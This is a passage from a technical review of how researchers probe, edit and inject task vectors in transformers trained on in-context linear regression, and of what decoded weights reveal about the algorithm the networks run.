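The unpenalised probe decoded best on both networks, but editing along it barely changed the output. On Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss was the same as with no edit. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction found by distributed alignment search (85° on Llama-2-7B and 90° on the toy transformer), while the ridge probe's was within 30°. The best ridge probe on Llama-2-7B still left about half the intervention loss, so even a good direction gave only partial control of the output.

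Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on others. But on the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, and still had almost no effect. Sampling noise can't explain the result in the main toy experiment, which used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. The low-variance components must have had small but real covariances with the target that the network did not use. A single component with almost no variance accounted for 92% of the probe's squared weight.

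Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss. This favours ridge in the comparison, but choosing among about a dozen penalties can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. Decoding error only rose as the penalty increased, so choosing the penalty by decoding error on the fitted data would have meant using none.

Neither testbed used in-context regression, so applying these results to regression weights is an inference. But the formula holds for any linear probe fitted by least squares, and the toy transformer has to infer its probabilities from the sequence, as it would regression weights. Extra data would help less than one might expect. With 25,600 sequences for 256 features, overfitting hardly affects R-squared, but an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 would still get a weight of about 0.6 for a target with variance 1. It is safer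 to use an unpenalised probe only for decoding and to steer with a separate ridge probe, with a penalty chosen by its effect on predictions.

A reverse probe also avoids the problem. As λ grows, the ridge probe's weights become proportional to the covariances, and a reverse probe for a single weight writes along exactly that direction. Quiet components therefore can't explain the 16 failures Kantamneni and colleagues reported.

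### Injecting the estimate into a prompt without examples

If one vector contains everything the network has inferred about the task, the network should be able to do the task with that vector in place of the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) tested this in language models on 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. They ran the examples with a dummy query and saved the state at the final arrow, the token just before the answer. They then inserted that state into a run with only the real query and an arrow. The models kept 80 to 90% of their accuracy with examples, compared with 10 to 20% without the inserted vector.

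*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* repeated the experiment in 2025 with transformers trained on six-dimensional regression. The vector was taken from the state at a label and injected at a placeholder token at the start of each prompt. With the injected vector, a three-layer network had a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. An eight-layer network's predictions with the vector were close to random, although it predicted well from examples. The vectors worked best with a moderate number of examples. In some networks they were clearest around the fourth example and then became less clear, while ordinary predictions remained good.

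A network that fails this test may still use a weight vector. The study suggests that the deeper networks may spread it over several layers. The injected run is also unlike anything in training, since the vector comes from a label but sits in the placeholder's position. The researchers repaired the eight-layer network by adding the error after injection to its training objective. Injecting the vector then worked almost as well as providing the examples, as long as the vector came from a middle or late layer. This shows that a transformer can keep the task in one vector, but it doesn't show that transformers trained without the added objective do so.

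A successful test is also ambiguous, because the vector may act as an example instead of a weight vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed transformers without softmax and found that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If both examples in the two-example problem have a weight of 1, their sum is an input of (2, 1) with a label of 3. This is a valid example for w = (2, −1), but the shortest weight vector that fits it is (1.2, 0.6), which predicts 2.4 for the query (1, 2) instead of 0. In their four-dimensional experiments, an injected vector performed about as well as one ordinary example.

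The injected vectors in the 2025 regression study must contain more information than one noiseless example provides. Under the study's weight distribution, one such example would leave at least 54% of the error, while the injected vectors left about 21%. Reading the implied weights from injected runs over many queries would show how close those weights are to w.

### When an intervention fails

One common reason an edit fails is that the network has other copies of the vector. With 40 noiseless examples in four dimensions, 37 labels could each hold a copy of the least-squares weights. If the query averages them equally, editing only the last label produces 1/37 of the predicted change. A response that is proportional to δ·q across queries but too small therefore suggests redundancy. Editing all the copies together should produce the full effect. Dong and colleagues give a reason why copies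 might form. In their model, task vectors preserved information when training randomly dropped tokens, but did not improve predictions otherwise.

Later layers may also recompute the weights from the examples. If they continue an iterative solver, they will treat the edit as an error and correct it. Starting from the least-squares weights plus δ, k further steps of gradient descent leave

(I − ηX^T X)^k δ

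In the two-example problem with η = 0.5 and δ = (0, 1), one more step reduces the edit to (−0.5, 0.5), and the prediction for (1, 2) rises by 0.5 instead of 2. The edit shrinks fastest along eigenvectors of X^T X with large eigenvalues. A network that fails the simple test in this way may therefore be using w as an intermediate estimate.

To test whether their language models return to the examples after forming a task vector, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and injected the task vector for another. In three pairs of tasks, the model performed the injected task with 77 to 95% accuracy, so it relied mainly on the vector. The same test for regression would inject a weight vector that contradicts the examples.

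Repeating an edit in every later layer can also prevent recomputation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a patch that does this by replacing the final token's state in the chosen layer and all later ones. In regression, a repeated edit is informative at y_n but not at the query, where replacing the last layer's state directly determines the answer.

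An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Emneby and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who warn that interventions can mislead if they push states to values that never occur naturally, because this may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one entry of a state holds a single weight that no later layer reads. Another entry is always zero without edits, but a later layer would double any value placed there and multiply it by the query. Swapping the component along the diagonal between these two entries, from a source with weight 0 into a base with weight 2, lowers both entries by 1. The prediction then changes by −2 times the query, exactly as if the network had used the new weight.

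The value along the diagonal came from a real run, so swapping alone doesn't prevent this. Distributed alignment search could select such a direction, because it selects directions by whether they produce the right output. Researchers can detect the problem by measuring how far the edit moves each principal component relative to its usual spread. In this example, the entry that is always zero would stand out.

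## What a decoded vector says about the algorithm

A transformer could compute the least-squares weights by any of several algorithms. Decoding the weights with a probe therefore doesn't show which one it used, even if controls rule out other obvious explanations for the probe's success and editing the decoded vector changes the predictions by the expected amount. Tests on data that differs from the training data narrow the choice by showing that trained networks don't run textbook least squares on every kind of input. Many of the failures, though, are what one would expect from a version of least squares tuned to the training data.

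### The argument and its gaps

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Algorithm A computes a quantity z.
2. A probe decodes z from the hidden states.
3. The model uses z to make its predictions.
4. Therefore, the model runs A.

Even if a probe decodes a vector z from a transformer and a particular algorithm computes z, it doesn't follow that the transformer runs that algorithm. For example, gradient descent from zero and closed-form ridge regression both compute the moment vector X^T y. The inference needs the further premise that no other algorithm computes z, which is false for both the moment vector and the least-squares weights.

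Whether an algorithm computes z depends on how one writes it. Gradient descent, for example, can update the labels without forming a weight vector. Decoding z also doesn't establish that the model uses it. Emneby and colleagues found accurate probes whose directions had almost no effect on the output. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that later layers of language models bypass some information present in the early layers.

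If adding δ to the stored weights changes the prediction by δ·q, the intervention shows that later layers take the dot product of those weights and the query q. Every algorithm that stores its final weights ends with this step, so the test can't show which algorithm the network used to obtain them.

### Comparing rivals

A finding supports an algorithm only if it is more probable under that algorithm than under its rivals. For two algorithms A and B, Bayes' rule gives

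P(A | finding) / P(B | finding) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)]

Suppose a researcher considers three methods equally likely: gradient descent with stored weights, closed-form ridge regression, and gradient descent that updates the labels. She then decodes X^T y at the last label. She might roughly guess that the chance of this result is 0.9 under each of the first two methods and 0.1 under label updating. The probability of label updating then falls from 33% to 5%, while the other two rise to 47% each. The result is substantial evidence against label updating, but it doesn't help her tell whether the network runs gradient descent with stored weights or ridge regression.

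Decoding a second vector adds less evidence about the algorithm when that vector is correlated with the first. On easy problems, the moment vector and the weights are strongly correlated, so a network that stores only the moment vector would pass a lenient test for both.

Dai and colleagues compared candidate algorithms in this way for hidden Markov models, systems that move between unseen states and emit a symbol from each. They tested 12 pretrained language models on 75 such systems. No candidate matched the language models' predictions on every system and at every sequence length. They ruled out Baum-Welch, which estimates the system's parameters explicitly, because it predicted well from short sequences while the language models improved only gradually. They proved that a transformer can implement each of the three remaining classes of algorithm, so a proof that a transformer can run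 an algorithm is weak evidence that a trained one does.

The network's size can also be evidence against a rival algorithm. Hagiwara argues that his two-layer networks are too shallow for many gradient steps because a construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* needs three layers for two steps, though someone might still find a more compact construction.

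### The case for the positive reading

The case that a network uses a particular algorithm is strongest when several separate predictions of that algorithm all hold. In the network that Akyürek and colleagues studied, X^T y appeared before the weights, both were decoded from label positions, and the same probing worked much less well on a control network. Another explanation would have to account for the order and location as well as the decoding. Other groups have found a causal effect in a few small networks, and an update rule that reproduces nearly every activation in simplified networks. Together, these results make it likely that some transformers compute regression weights in recognisable stages. But the results come from different networks, so they don't identify the algorithm in any one of them.

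Gibson and colleagues gathered more complete evidence about which algorithms transformers use when trained on Markov chains. They varied the number of chains in the training data and the length of training, and compared each network's outputs with four ideal predictors. They also measured attention patterns and traced circuits by replacing the signal between two components with its average. The attention patterns changed at the same points as the outputs, which would be hard to explain if the patterns were by-products. With an intermediate number of chains, the networks first generalised to new chains and later switched to memorised ones, so a claim about a network's algorithm should also state how long the network had trained. A regression study could track decoded weights, predictions and intervention effects across training in the same way.

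Some apparent matches must occur whatever the mechanism. Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model and fitted a linear probe R from its hidden states h to the recent symbols z. The matrix T is the best linear predictor from those symbols. They found that the product TR was almost identical to the network's output matrix W, and took this as support for a two-step account in which attention collects the recent symbols and the output layer applies T. But regressing the ideal outputs Tz directly on h also gives TR. If the network's outputs Wh match Tz, that regression will return approximately W, even if R decodes individual symbols badly. The agreement between the matrices therefore adds little to the agreement between the outputs, and the probe's accuracy on each symbol is better evidence for the two-step account.

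### What happens when the data change

Two methods that agree on ordinary problems may disagree on unusual ones. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless problems with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. In the main experiment, all training inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace. The network predicted well on new problems from that subspace but failed on inputs from the orthogonal subspace and from the full space. Least squares works in all three cases. The results were nearly identical when Hill and colleagues restricted the weight vectors instead of the inputs.

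They also found that, on ordinary problems with more examples than dimensions, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the networks'. Training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

This gap matters less than it sounds, because least squares has no error except rounding on noiseless data, so any approximate method will look far worse. Garg and colleagues' similar network reached an error of 0.0006 per dimension, which ridge regression with a penalty of about one third would match on Gaussian data. Hill and colleagues' own ridge baseline was also orders of magnitude worse than least squares. Akyürek and colleagues counted a difference below 0.01 as close agreement, so an error of 0.0006 fits both papers' descriptions. An error of that size rules out exact least squares but not approximate versions of it.

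The failures outside the subspace are more serious, but they mean different things in the two experiments. When training restricts the inputs, the network gets no information about how to represent the missing directions. It could run a sound algorithm on badly represented inputs. When training restricts the weights, the network sees inputs in every direction, so this excuse isn't available. The best strategy for that training distribution is then to ignore the part of each input outside the weight subspace and run least squares on the rest. For 40 examples whose true weights lie entirely in the orthogonal subspace, this strategy has an expected squared error of

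10 × (1 + 10/29) ≈ 13.4

which is worse than the error of 10 from always predicting zero. The labels look like pure noise to it, and it fits the noise. A network could therefore run least squares perfectly within the training subspace and fail badly outside it.

Another result from Hill and colleagues supports this interpretation. They trained networks on weight vectors from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and each network's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of its subspace. Ordinary least squares in 20 dimensions needs 20 examples. With only five, it recovers on average a quarter of the squared length of the weight vector. The networks had learned which weights were likely, so they needed fewer examples.

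### A version fitted to the training data

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analysed a network whose algorithm is known. It has one attention layer without softmax, and its best parameters make it perform a single step of projected gradient descent:

ŷ = (1/n) q^T B X^T y

Training determines the matrix B. If the training weights come from one r-dimensional subspace, B approaches the projection onto that subspace as the prompts get longer. If the test weights come from a subspace at angle θ to it, the network recovers only the part of them inside the training subspace, even with many noiseless examples, and its error approaches r sin²θ. It loses half the weights' variance at 45 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. The network fails on new data even though it runs gradient descent, so failure on new data alone can't show that a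 network has no such algorithm.

Training on two orthogonal subspaces gives a different result, with B approaching the projection onto their combined span. The network also handles weights that lie between the two subspaces, although such weights have essentially zero probability in training. For r = 10 and no noise, Kwon and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error below 1 with at least 190 examples. They found the same behaviour in GPT-2-style networks, and *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports it for nonlinear functions too. These results support Zhao's summary that the algorithm "is shaped by the distribution on which it was learned".

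Changing the size of the inputs further distinguishes the candidate algorithms. Hill and colleagues multiplied all inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. Least squares was unaffected, while the error of a network trained at one scale grew rapidly. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would also fail. In the two-example problem with a step size of 0.5, if the inputs are doubled, each step multiplies the error along one direction by −4.2, so two steps make it 18 times larger. Training on three input scales made the network much more robust.

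| Method | Weights outside the training subspace | Much larger inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact least squares | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | Succeeds | Fails |
| Least squares within the training subspace | Fails | Succeeds |
| Projected gradient descent, fixed step size | Fails | Fails |
| Hill and colleagues' networks | Fail | Fail |

The two network results come from networks trained on different data. Both match projected gradient descent, but they would also match a network that had learned no general method and had only fitted its training distribution closely. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to predict the size of the errors by fitting the projection and step sizes on ordinary data, then calculating the error for each angle and input scale before testing the network. If she can adjust the algorithm after every failure, no result could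 disprove the claim that the network runs "a version of" gradient descent.

In one test of this kind, Hill and colleagues projected the test inputs onto the training subspace, ran least squares, and found that its errors differed from the network's. The network therefore does not cleanly ignore the part of each input outside that subspace. But they tested the network trained on restricted inputs, and its training never rewarded ignoring that part. Repeating the test on the network trained on restricted weights would be fairer, since ignoring that part is the best strategy there.

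Evidence from altered prompts is harder to reconcile with a single shared algorithm. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which change a prompt to spoil the prediction. The attacks transferred poorly from transformers to classical algorithms and between transformers trained from different random seeds. If those transformers were trained on the same distribution, the distribution can't explain the differences between them.

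### Limits on the output

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They trained over 30 small transformers on functions f(x) = ax + b and argue that the models learned these functions only in the sense that they predict accurately on functions like those in training, and do not work out a and b from the examples.

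In the experiments below, a, b and the inputs had a standard deviation of 1 in training. At test time, Naim and colleagues widened the distribution of a and b. The numbers are average squared errors.

| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

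Least squares makes no error on any of these problems. By the last column, the transformer does far worse than averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs, a method that never estimates a or b. Training on wider distributions extended the range in which the networks worked, but made them less precise within the original range.

The networks' outputs also stopped at upper and lower limits, often close to the most extreme values in training. Naim and colleagues conjecture that the networks memorised these values. The architecture may be a simpler explanation, because GPT-2 normalises the last hidden state before the output layer, which limits how large any output can be. A network with this design could compute a and b correctly and still be unable to output a large answer. To check this, one could keep the unusual function but choose queries small enough that the correct answers stay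 within the limits. If the predictions are then right, the fault lies in the output, but if they are still wrong, the network has probably inferred the wrong function.

### Comparing decoded, implied and solver weights

Probing can help locate such a failure. For each sequence, a researcher can compute the decoded weights from the probe, the implied weights from the network's predictions, and the solver's weights from the textbook algorithm. Each pattern of agreement among these vectors suggests a different explanation.

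| Which weights agree | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The network reaches the solver's answer by an unknown route | Earlier layers and changed data |
| Decoded and implied, but not solver | The network uses a different estimator, and the probe reads it | Ridge or projected weights |
| Decoded and solver, but not implied | The network doesn't use the vector, or uses it inaccurately | An intervention, and smaller queries |
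| Implied and solver, but not decoded | The network stores no weight vector, or the probe can't read it | A new probe, and other targets |
| None | The estimate is poor, or the output isn't linear | Accuracy, and the fit of the implied weights |

Decoded weights agree with the solver's weights partly because the researcher usually trains the probe to predict them. It is more informative to compare the errors in the decoded weights with the errors in the implied weights. In the two-example problem, the solver's weights are (2, −1). If the implied weights are (1.8, −0.7) and the decoded weights are (1.9, −0.8), both differ from the solver's in nearly the same direction. If this happens across many sequences, the probe is probably reading the estimate the model uses to make its predictions. But two unrelated estimates could have similar errors simply because both vectors are shorter than the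 solver's. The researcher should therefore regress each set of errors on the solver's weights and compare only the residuals.

Akyürek and colleagues compared implied weights with solvers on eight-dimensional problems, but they decoded weights on four-dimensional ones, so their results don't show whether the decoded and implied weights have the same errors.

The comparison is most useful when the data change, because the probe or the network can fail without the other. A probe learns which directions of the hidden state to read, and those directions may carry different information on new data. Hill and colleagues found signs of this in the last layer. For ordinary prompts, 98.5% of the hidden states' length lay along two nearly fixed directions. A test based on those directions classified 94% of prompts from the training subspace as ordinary, but only 19% of prompts from the orthogonal subspace.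 A probe fitted on ordinary prompts could therefore fail on new ones even if the network still predicted well. Fitting a second probe to the new data would show whether the weights were still decodable in another format.

A probe for X^T y can also keep working on unfamiliar weights when the network's predictions fail. This would happen if the network stored X^T y in full at the last label and discarded the part outside its training subspace only in a later layer. Decoding would then show that the early computation generalises and that the fault comes later.

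Implied weights can also be misread. Hill and colleagues computed them for a network trained only on weights from a subspace. The implied weights had an average length of 0.35 inside the subspace and 0.04 outside it, which they take as evidence that the network depends on its training distribution. But exact least squares would also give weights inside the subspace if the true weights of the test examples lay there. The result is evidence of a restriction only for examples whose true weights extend outside the subspace.

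### Few examples and curved predictions

The comparison assumes that a single weight vector can describe the network's predictions. With few examples, this was only approximately true of Akyürek and colleagues' network, though the linear fit gradually improved with more examples. Ridge regression's predictions are exactly linear in the query for any number of examples, so the network wasn't running exact ridge regression when it had few.

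For any vector v, the average squared difference between the predictions p(q) and v·q splits into two parts:

E[(p(q) − v·q)²] = E[(p(q) − w_implied·q)²] + (v − w_implied)^T Λ (v − w_implied)

Here Λ is the average of qq^T over the queries. The first part is the curvature that no weight vector can capture. If the linear fit has an R-squared of 0.9, no probe can account for more than 90% of the variance in the predictions.

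Softmax attention is one possible source of this curvature. Consider a layer with two heads like those in He and colleagues' trained networks, with ω = ±1 and μ = ±2. For the two-example problem, its prediction simplifies to

ŷ = −2 tanh(q_2 / 2)

where q_2 is the second coordinate of the query. The layer predicts −0.92 for the query (0, 1) and −1.93 for (0, 4). The first query implies a second weight of −0.92 and the other a weight of −0.48. With many Gaussian inputs, the curvature disappears. Weighting inputs by exp(ω x·q) shifts their average from zero to ωq, so the weighted average label becomes ω w·q, which is linear in the query. A 16-layer network could have other sources of curvature, but this one would produce the gradual change that Akyürek and colleagues observed.

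Problems with few examples are also where the textbook methods differ most, so avoiding them would discard some of the best evidence. On these problems, it is safer to compare the network's predictions with each solver's query by query, and to report the R-squared of the linear fit next to any implied weights. A difference between two solvers can't help identify the network's algorithm if it is smaller than the part of the network's predictions that no weight vector explains.
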